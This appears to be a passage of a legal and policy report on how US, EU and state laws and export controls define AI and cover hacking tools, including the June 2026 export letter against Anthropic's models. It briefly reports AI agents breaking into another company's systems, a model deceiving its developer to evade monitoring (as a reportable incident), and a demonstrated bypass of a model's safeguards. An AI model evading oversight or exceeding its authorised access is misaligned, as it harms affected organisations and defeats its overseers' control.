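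Executive Order 14409 differs most from the AI Act in how it treats narrow but skilled models. The EU cannot apply its strictest duties to a model that only finds flaws, because such a model isn't general-purpose. The order has no condition on generality, parameters or compute, so a specialised bug-finding model that beat every frontier model on the benchmark could be a covered frontier model, and so could a small distilled one. The order uses "covered frontier model" only as a label for whatever passes the threshold, though a lawyer could object that "frontier" implies a general model near the state of the art, as it does in US intelligence guidance.

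The gap in the order is that developers that don't take part have no duties, and the companies behind open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro have little reason to volunteer. The government can test a published model itself and designate it, but 30 days of early access would be useless for a model that anyone can already download.

The lack of an AI definition could also affect who is eligible for federal grants. The order required OMB to find out whether grants could go to applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Title 15 suggests that a symbolic solver would count as AI for this purpose, but M-25-21 suggests it would not, and the order doesn't specify which definition applies.

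### What is known about the framework

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the testing metrics were also undisclosed.

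Pressure to publish the framework has had no visible effect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September and criticism of the framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still not public. In mid-October, Conner wrote that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain directly, because AISI tests the same companies' models before and after release. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses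 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some tasks may rely on flaws that nobody has repaired yet. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process and does not classify the voluntary framework. The framework is a set of procedures for companies, and publishing it would not help an attacker.

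Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how a legal threshold is applied. A competitor or journalist can roughly estimate which models exceed a compute threshold, but not which exceed one based on a secret score. They therefore cannot tell whether the NSA treats two equally capable models alike, or whether it has moved the threshold since August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), whose web address refers to strengthening this order, argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence it can verify. AISI's practice suggests a middle way, which is to publish how many runs succeeded, how long they took and what they cost, while keeping the details of its networks private.

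### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

Executive Order 14434, which Trump issued on 29 September 2026, requires executive branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes. The order defines the new term as everything that "artificial intelligence" covers in section 9401(3) of Title 15, so the legal boundary has not moved. The spam filter with three learned weights counts as Super Intelligence under the order, and the scripted attack kit probably does not.

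The name has a different meaning in the industry, where, Giella explains, developers typically use "superintelligence", as one word, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Readers could easily assume that the term in a federal document covers only the most powerful models, but there it also includes junk-mail filters.

Wiley's alert explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until somebody amends them, so Executive Order 14409 still uses "AI model". But the White House's fact sheet for the new order retroactively called a March 2026 policy document the "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework", according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a website that tracks public promises. The day after Trump signed the new order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, directed state agencies to keep using "artificial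 intelligence". Wiley's concern for a security company that sells in several places is that federal wording could diverge from that of state laws, international standards and the company's own compliance programme.

The order's other instruction could change more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, which made it due on 28 November. No draft was public by 6 December 2026, when Giella still gave the Title 15 wording as the definition in use. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because his task was to send the text to the president, not to publish it.

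Kratsios could keep the Title 15 definition under a new name, or he could limit it to the most capable systems, as the word "super" implies. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will use the term only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. A narrow definition would leave out the classifier and probably the small language model. Wiley expects any change to affect the law on the national AI initiative, the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for federal work on AI standards, which cover AI of every size. M-25-21 would not change automatically, because it takes its definition of AI from section 238(g). If Congress replaced only the Title 15 definition, a malware classifier could still count as AI under the rules for federal agencies' use of it, even though it would not count as Super Intelligence in the agencies' documents.

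### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its definition of an AI model follows the OECD's revised wording, so to qualify, a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later tuning.

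A company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself. The law therefore does not cover a security firm that tunes another company's frontier model, much as the Commission's one-third rule protects small firms in the EU. Frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state.

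The law covers hacking through its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include a cyberattack that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Expert-level help to a human counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

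So the cyber trigger depends on who is in charge of the attack. Suppose a gang has a frontier model write ransomware, approves every target and causes $2 billion in damage at hospitals. The model contributed to the damage, but people supervised the attack, so the attack may fall outside the cyber category. It would fall inside if the model had chosen the targets alone. This makes some sense, because the legislature was worried about models that act by themselves, but an attack with a human in charge can do as much damage. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI did almost all of the work, so a court would have to decide whether the little that people did was "meaningful".

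Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The list covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, and loss of control with the same result. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's systems is not by itself on the list. Agents did this in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but there is no report that anyone was hurt, so the developer would have to report it only if the agents had also deceived their developer in the way described above.

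New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, as well as models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. It is the only one of these laws whose drafters explicitly addressed distillation as a way around a compute threshold. Its cyber trigger was also wider. It had no separate cyberattack category and instead covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence that a model commits without meaningful human intervention and that kills or injures 100 people or does $1 billion in damage.

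Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue cutoff. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws plainly exclude tools A to D, and tool E is several orders of magnitude below the threshold.

The federal government may try to override these state laws. According to Ropes & Gray, Trump directed agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

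### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which puts all three at odds with the White House.

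The proposals differ in how much they would require before a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval for an advanced model. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 rules out that kind of licence for its own framework. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

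The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would cover the Hugging Face incident more directly than California's reporting rule does, because developers would be liable for what the agents did to the outside company, whether or not anyone was injured. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply before the middle of 2028. By comparison, models in 2026 took about eight months to go from first finishing AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network to breaking into its hardest network in every run.

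## Do export control lists ask whether a hacking tool uses AI?

The entries for hacking tools on the US export control list do not mention AI. They describe what a tool does, such as producing, controlling or delivering software that breaks into computers. Export controls therefore cover some hand-written attack software that the AI Act and the US definitions of AI leave out. The largest gap in export controls is software that anyone can download.

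### How a control list works

An export control list names goods, software and technology that a company may need a government licence to send abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4D004, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. An A in place of the D means equipment, and an E means technology, the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

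An exporter first checks whether the regulations apply, because they exclude most published software. The exporter then compares the product with the entries on the control list. A product that fits none of them is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence unless the country is under embargo, the customer is under sanctions or the intended use is forbidden. If an entry fits, a chart shows which destinations need a licence. Even then, a "license exception", a standing permission with conditions, may remove the need to apply.

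### What the cyber entries cover

The US entries on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on common lists of weapons and of goods with both civil and military uses. Each country then writes the lists into its own law. In 2013 the members added entries on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The US versions, in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of August 2026, are:

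| Number | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing the items in 4A005 and 4D004 |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

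The BIS definition in force in August 2026 sets two conditions for intrusion software. First, its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed area of the computer. Second, it must either extract or modify data, or change how a program runs so that the program executes instructions from outside. Spyware that hides from a phone's security software and copies messages meets both conditions. A crude script that deletes every file may do more damage, but it fails the first condition if it doesn't hide or defeat any protection.

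The list covers systems that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, along with the technology in the table, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware company's customers buy a console that infects phones and collects what they send back, so a control on the console covers the sale that worried the Wassenaar members. If the spyware itself were controlled, anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would be exporting it, and antivirus companies could not freely send each other samples. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* confirm that a researcher may send an exploit privately to a foreign vendor without permission, and that BIS would not make a company reveal an unknown flaw to get a licence.

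Entry 4E001.c fits awkwardly with this approach. Security researchers exchange working exploits and explanations of how to develop them, often in the same email. An unpublished explanation may need a licence to go abroad, even though the exploit itself can be sent without one.

### The dispute with security researchers

BIS proposed its first version of the controls in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. The entries in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) covered the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. Read literally, "communication with" could include a researcher's program that exchanges messages with malware to study it.

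BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports that many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. They expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and many warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. The US government decided that amending its own proposal would not be enough and went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

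The members published the result in December 2017. They replaced the broad wording with "command and control", which describes an attacker's console more closely. They also excluded software that only provides updates and does so with the system owner's permission. An ordinary updater might otherwise have looked like a delivery tool, because it also changes how other programs run.

The most important change for researchers was a note to the technology entries. It exempts "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

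For example, suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software, writes an exploit and adds an unpublished explanation of how it defeats the operating system's protections. The exploit was never on the list. The explanation could have needed a license under the 2015 proposal, but the researcher can now send it to the company freely as vulnerability disclosure. Sending it to a friend in Berlin who has no part in fixing the flaw is not vulnerability disclosure, so the researcher would have to rely on a license exception.

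BIS adopted the new text in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay. BIS received only 12 comments this time, which suggests that the changes had met most of the objections. Some commenters still found the two exclusions too narrow, because researchers also share information that isn't tied to a particular repair. BIS did not change the definitions in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022). It replied that the controls do not cover much of what worried these commenters, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics.

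BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more licence applications a year at 29.6 minutes each, or about 84 hours in total. At $30 an hour, that comes to $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody supplied a better figure. The commenter was probably right about the total cost, because the estimate counts only the time needed to submit applications. Companies also have to work out whether they need to apply, and lawyers charge far more than $30 an hour for that work.

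### License Exception ACE

The US rule also created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Exporters would otherwise need a license to send 4D004 items to almost every country except Canada, but under ACE the requirement depends mostly on the customer. The strictest conditions short of an embargo apply to countries that raise national security concerns or are under a US arms embargo, and China is in both groups.

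Suppose an American company sells a command-and-control program that it has never published and that contains no encryption. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* leads to these results:

| Customer | Does ACE allow the sale? |
|---|---|
| Private security firm in Japan | Yes |
| Private bank in China | Yes, because banks get favourable treatment |
| Chinese company's response team that needs the program to deal with a breach | Yes |
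| Chinese consultancy that wants to improve its skills | No |
| Chinese ministry, or a person acting for it | No |
| Any customer in Iran | No |
| Any customer that the seller has reason to know will use it to break into systems without permission | No |

Insurers, civil hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies get the same favourable treatment as banks. If the answer is "no", the seller must apply for a licence, which BIS may grant.

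ACE also covers most "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A Chinese engineer at an American security company can therefore usually work on the product, unless the engineer is acting for the Chinese government. One commenter warned that this condition would discourage cooperation with foreign bug hunters, because companies would have to check their affiliations before talking to them. BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the condition.

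These rules come closest to separating attack from defence in the last row of the table. The owner's permission is a condition of the sale, and the seller has to consider what it knows about the buyer. But ACE does not protect against a buyer who hides its plans well.

### Penetration testers

Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their tools do much of what 4D004 describes, and BIS answered several questions about these tools.

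Many tools fall outside the entry because they don't launch intrusion software. BIS mentions port scanners, which list the open connections on a computer, and vulnerability scanners, which find flaws without exploiting them to extract data. Under the definition of intrusion software, a testing tool that isn't designed to avoid detection is also outside the entry, so an attack tool that is easy to detect can be free of controls while one that is harder to detect but has the same effect is controlled.

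Commercial testing products that launch intrusion software often use encryption, and a product that encrypts its traffic with a standard cipher usually falls under 5D002, an older entry for encryption software. That entry takes priority over 4D004 while the encryption is usable, and it has its own license exception, ENC. In 2022 BIS extended ACE's ban on known unauthorised use to ENC, because sellers could otherwise have avoided the ban by adding encryption to an attack tool.

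Whether a tester needs a licence also depends on how they use the software. A tester who runs it from a server in the United States against a client abroad is not exporting it and needs no licence. Taking it abroad temporarily on a laptop is an export, but it usually qualifies for an exception for tools of the trade. Installing a copy on the client's network could require a licence.

Training can also count as an export. BIS considered the case of an American incident responder who trains a corporate partner's security staff in a country such as China. ACE allows this, but if government officials from that country attend and the trainer releases controlled material, the trainer needs a licence.

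### Software that anyone can download

US export rules do not apply to published software and technology, which broadly means material the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Encryption software must meet extra conditions to qualify, chiefly that its source code is public. The free version of Metasploit, the scripted attack kit, is published, so people anywhere can download it, including people ACE would exclude. If a company sells a similar kit only to selected customers, it has to check whether 4D004 or 5D002 covers it.

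The same published-software exclusion covers open-weight models. Cisco did not need to show that Foundation-Sec-8B is harmless before posting its parameters. Developers of larger open models would not need to either, and neither would an American company whose open model was as good at hacking as the leading closed ones.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. A licence cannot keep a program from a foreign government that can already download it, and a rule against publishing would prevent researchers from warning the public about flaws. The exclusion works less well at first publication, when nobody else has the program yet. A developer can publish a tool that it would need a licence to sell to a Chinese ministry, and the ministry can then download it. The loss of sales deters software companies from doing this, but some AI developers publish models as part of their business.

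### The EU list and unlisted surveillance tools

In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of items with both civil and military uses. Its Annex I repeats the Wassenaar entries under the same numbers, so a German company with an unpublished command-and-control program also has to check entry 4D004. The list excludes software in the public domain.

Article 5 of the regulation also covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs authorisation if a national authority tells it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

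For example, suppose a French company sells a program that uses a trained classifier to read intercepted messages and pick out the writers most likely to organise protests. Even if the program fits no list entry, the authority can stop its sale to a government that jails protesters. It could also stop the sale if the program used a hand-written list of keywords instead, because Article 5 depends on what the product is for and who will use it, not on whether it uses AI.

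Article 5 covers only surveillance, so it does not apply to a worm that wipes disks without collecting data. It should not burden most defensive tools either, because a recital treats products used purely for network security as generally free of these risks.

### The entry for model weights

The US list has had one entry written for AI models, 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10^26 operations whose weights had not been published. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, subject to an exception.

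BIS's rule accounted for distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it. Suppose a company used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 30% of them on unpublished data from a model with unpublished weights that had taken 8 × 10^25 to train. The total is at least 1.4 × 10^26, so 4E091 would cover the new model although its own training was below the threshold. The European Commission's method does not count the training of the model that generated the data.

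The threshold could also rise, because the entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. Companies that tuned open models could also add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the total if that was higher, without needing a licence. The security firm in the earlier example, which tuned a model on five billion tokens, used about a hundred-thousandth of that.

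None of these conditions measured hacking ability, so entry 4E091 covered large closed models whether or not they could hack. Entry 4D004 covers hacking functions, including those performed without AI.

Accounts of what happened to 4E091 differ because its status changed in stages. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rescission was described as "announced" in one version of the press release and "initiated" in another. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not yet taken the steps to rescind it (GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026)). The entry was still in the online regulations on 12 August 2026.

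Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investors' newsletter. The new rule took effect on 19 November and restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A full repeal would also remove 4E091, but the announcement by BIS (2026) covers remote access to chips and servers and does not mention model weights, so an exporter should confirm the deletion in the current list. 4E091 had gone unenforced since May 2025, and Commerce used a letter to control Anthropic's models in June 2026.

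### The six tools on the US list

| Tool | Position under the cyber entries | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Scripted attack kit | Free version: outside the rules. Unpublished commercial version: 4D004, or 5D002 with encryption | Publication |
| B. Worm | Not covered if it is intrusion software; EAR99 | Military design |
| C. Bug finder | Not covered if it only finds flaws | Producing exploits that defeat protections |
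| D. Trained classifier | Not covered | Building it into a program that generates malware |
| E. Small open-weight language model | Published version: outside the rules | Private sale of a version tuned to write exploits |
| F. Frontier model as an agent | Use through a US server is not an export of the software; an exported model is probably not covered | Modification for exploit writing, or a surrounding program built for attacks |

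The result is odd for worms, which both break into computers and deliver copies of themselves. When intrusion software also delivers other intrusion software, BIS still classifies it as intrusion software, which is not on the list. A worm built for the armed forces may instead be a defence article under the State Department's separate munitions rules, which take priority.

A bug finder that only lists crashes resembles the vulnerability scanner that BIS excludes. A system that also turns flaws into working exploits, as Mayhem did in the 2016 contest, is more likely to fall under 4D004, since it generates software that may defeat a computer's protections. The symbolic solver might also fall under an older entry, 4D993, which mentions software that checks large programs by "mathematical and analytical techniques". That entry refers to a technique, but its heading seems to limit it to real-time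 processing equipment, and it restricts exports to only a few destination countries.

Defensive classifiers do nothing that 4D004 covers. Classifiers that malware authors use to test whether a new program will escape detection are a harder case. They help with developing intrusion software, but the entry for development software, 4D001.a, covers only tools for building consoles and delivery systems. A testing classifier that only returns a score is therefore probably outside the list. 4D004 would probably apply to a program that kept rewriting malware until the classifier no longer flagged it, because that program would be generating intrusion software.

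The frontier agent is a different case because its users abroad normally receive only its answers. An exploit in an answer is not a controlled item, but unpublished instructions for developing one could come under 4E001.c, and an unpublished command-and-control program that the agent wrote for a foreign customer could come under 4D004. The company running the model would then have to check who each customer is, as any other exporter would, but across millions of conversations.

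### Is a model that writes exploits "specially designed" for it?

Entry 4D004 would cover an exported frontier model only if its developer "specially designed" or modified it to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. Under BIS's definition, software can count as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function in the entry, unless one of several exceptions applies. One exception covers software developed for general purposes, without knowledge that it was for use with a particular product or type of product. The developer must prove this with documents from the time of development.

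BIS illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage door opener. Someone could use its coded signal to set off an explosive, but the opener is not specially designed for detonation because it has a limited range and simpler coding than detonation equipment usually needs. A transmitter with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed for detonation.

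A frontier model's usefulness for other work is not enough by itself to exclude it from control as the garage door opener is excluded. A developer could argue that the two are alike, since the training that lets the model write exploits also lets it write payroll software. But the opener is excluded partly because it would do the dangerous job badly, whereas frontier models such as GPT-6.2 Astra do it well. BIS also notes that different products can share properties that are peculiarly responsible for a controlled function. The developer would do better to rely on the exception for general-purpose software.

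Whether that exception applies depends on the company's records. It probably applies if they show that engineers built a general model and tested its hacking ability for safety reasons. Records of a training programme meant to make the model better at writing exploits would make that less likely. The entry also covers software "modified" for the listed functions, so a version tuned specifically to write exploits could qualify even if the original model did not. Anthropic's Mythos is a harder case because it differs from Fable only in having fewer restrictions, and removing a restriction gives users access to an ability the model already had.

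The program around the model is easier to classify. Suppose a company writes software that gives a model a list of targets, launches the model's exploits while avoiding detection, and manages the compromised computers. That software delivers and commands intrusion software, so 4D004 probably covers it unless the company publishes it. The list would then control a program that a competent team could replace in weeks, but not the model that finds the flaws.

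It is also unclear whether weights are software. The regulations define software as a collection of programs, and BIS put weights in the technology group when it wrote 4E091. If weights are technology, the relevant entry is 4E001.c, which covers information necessary for developing intrusion software. People developed such software for decades without language models, so it would be hard to call any model's weights necessary. BIS has not discussed language models in its published answers on the cyber entries, but a developer can ask the bureau for a formal classification before exporting the weights.

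## How did the US put two named AI models under export control?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put two AI models under export control without using its control list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent their developer, Anthropic, a letter that named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required a licence before any foreign person could have them. He did not rely on a definition of AI or a test for whether a model is dangerous. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, but whether it had the power to impose it is still unsettled.

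### Eighteen days in June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered exports, re-exports and transfers of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Under US export rules, "foreign person" includes everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and every company incorporated abroad, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter also threatened prosecution, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

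Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The fullest account of the government's side came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The company was reportedly Amazon, and Semafor's *US releases powerful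 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mentions warnings from other companies too. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, though it also sells its own AI models.

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without anyone evading their safeguards. The US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and none had found a method that unlocked its hacking abilities in general. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow failure, and argued that if the government withdrew models over such failures, companies could hardly release new ones.

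Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because neither side has published the demonstration. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all to the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The comparison matters whoever is right about the demonstration, because if an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5, removing Fable did little for security.

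On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) quotes him on "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't mention Fable, which remained unavailable.

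The version with fewer safeguards became available again first, even though the dispute was about weak safeguards, because Commerce was now relying on who the users were. It could approve a list of power companies and security firms, whereas the safety of a public product depends on the safeguards in dispute.

Commerce ended the directive altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and both models were available again the next day.

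### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it limited the release at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further and describes the partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

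There is no sign that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress concludes that what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier affected OpenAI's decision. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, because Executive Order 14409 had already invited developers to show the government their models before release.

### What an "is informed" letter does

BIS can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a public rule has often followed. Anthropic's letter was much broader,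 restricting exports of two AI models to almost everyone outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get or use it. The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

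Neither ground requires BIS to decide what AI is. Section 744.22(b) covers items of every kind, so BIS could also send a letter about an unpublished attack kit or a commercial bug finder that contains no machine learning. It could not send one about the free version of Metasploit or about Foundation-Sec-8B, because the regulations do not cover published software and models. BIS must also know whom to send the letter to, and worm authors are rarely identified.

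A letter that names a product becomes harder to apply once the product changes. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and people could dispute whether a letter about "Claude Fable 5" would cover such an update. The European Commission treats versions from one main training run as the same model, but a product name comes with no such rule.

A letter about one model can also disable many tools that depend on it. Suppose a security firm sells a program that sends suspicious code to Fable and passes the analysis to a hospital. On 12 June that program would have lost access to Fable, though neither the firm nor the hospital had received a letter. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every tool that called the two models, including those that used them under another name or switched to them automatically, and to find out which foreign employees could use them.

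### Is a prompt an export?

Most of the legal argument is about what crosses a border when someone uses a model on a company's server. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates control of a model's weights, of its dangerous answers and of any access to it. The case for an export differs for each kind of transaction:

| Transaction | What the foreign person gets | Is it an export? |
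|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic engineer from abroad works directly with the weights | The model itself | Probably, if the weights are controlled technology |
| A user abroad sends a prompt | An answer | No, on the department's past view of remote software |
| A foreign user in the United States sends a prompt | An answer | Only if access counts as a "release" of technology |
| A user receives unpublished instructions for building intrusion software | Information that may itself be on the control list | Possibly, for that answer |

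The engineer is the easiest case for Commerce, but Rozenshtein points out that control could still keep the researchers who might repair the safeguards away from the model, and that in the longer run it would make foreign talent harder to recruit. The second letter removed these problems for Mythos by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

To control access by ordinary foreign users in the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised the rule in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Harvard Law Review applies the same reasoning to Fable, whose users never see its weights, architecture or source code. If that reasoning is right, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the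 country.

The department's own advisory opinions weigh against its position on users abroad. In 2009 BIS told a company that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. Mayer Brown also cites an opinion from 2011 and notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The opinions support the view that a foreign customer can use software on an American server without anyone exporting it.

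Under the opinions, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises them, there is no export as long as the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. That condition matters for hacking because a frontier model, unlike an accounting program on a server, can return instructions that might themselves be on the control list. BIS had little reason to consider this possibility in 2014. The opinions are therefore good evidence that access alone is not an export, but weaker evidence about whether a model's output is one.

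### The distillation argument

Commerce would probably reply that access to a model can amount to getting the model. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distil its models by questioning them systematically. On this argument, if a rival can acquire much of Fable's ability through prompts, then answering those prompts gradually releases the technology.

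Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, though this is slow and difficult. The deemed export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of such extraction has not counted as a release.

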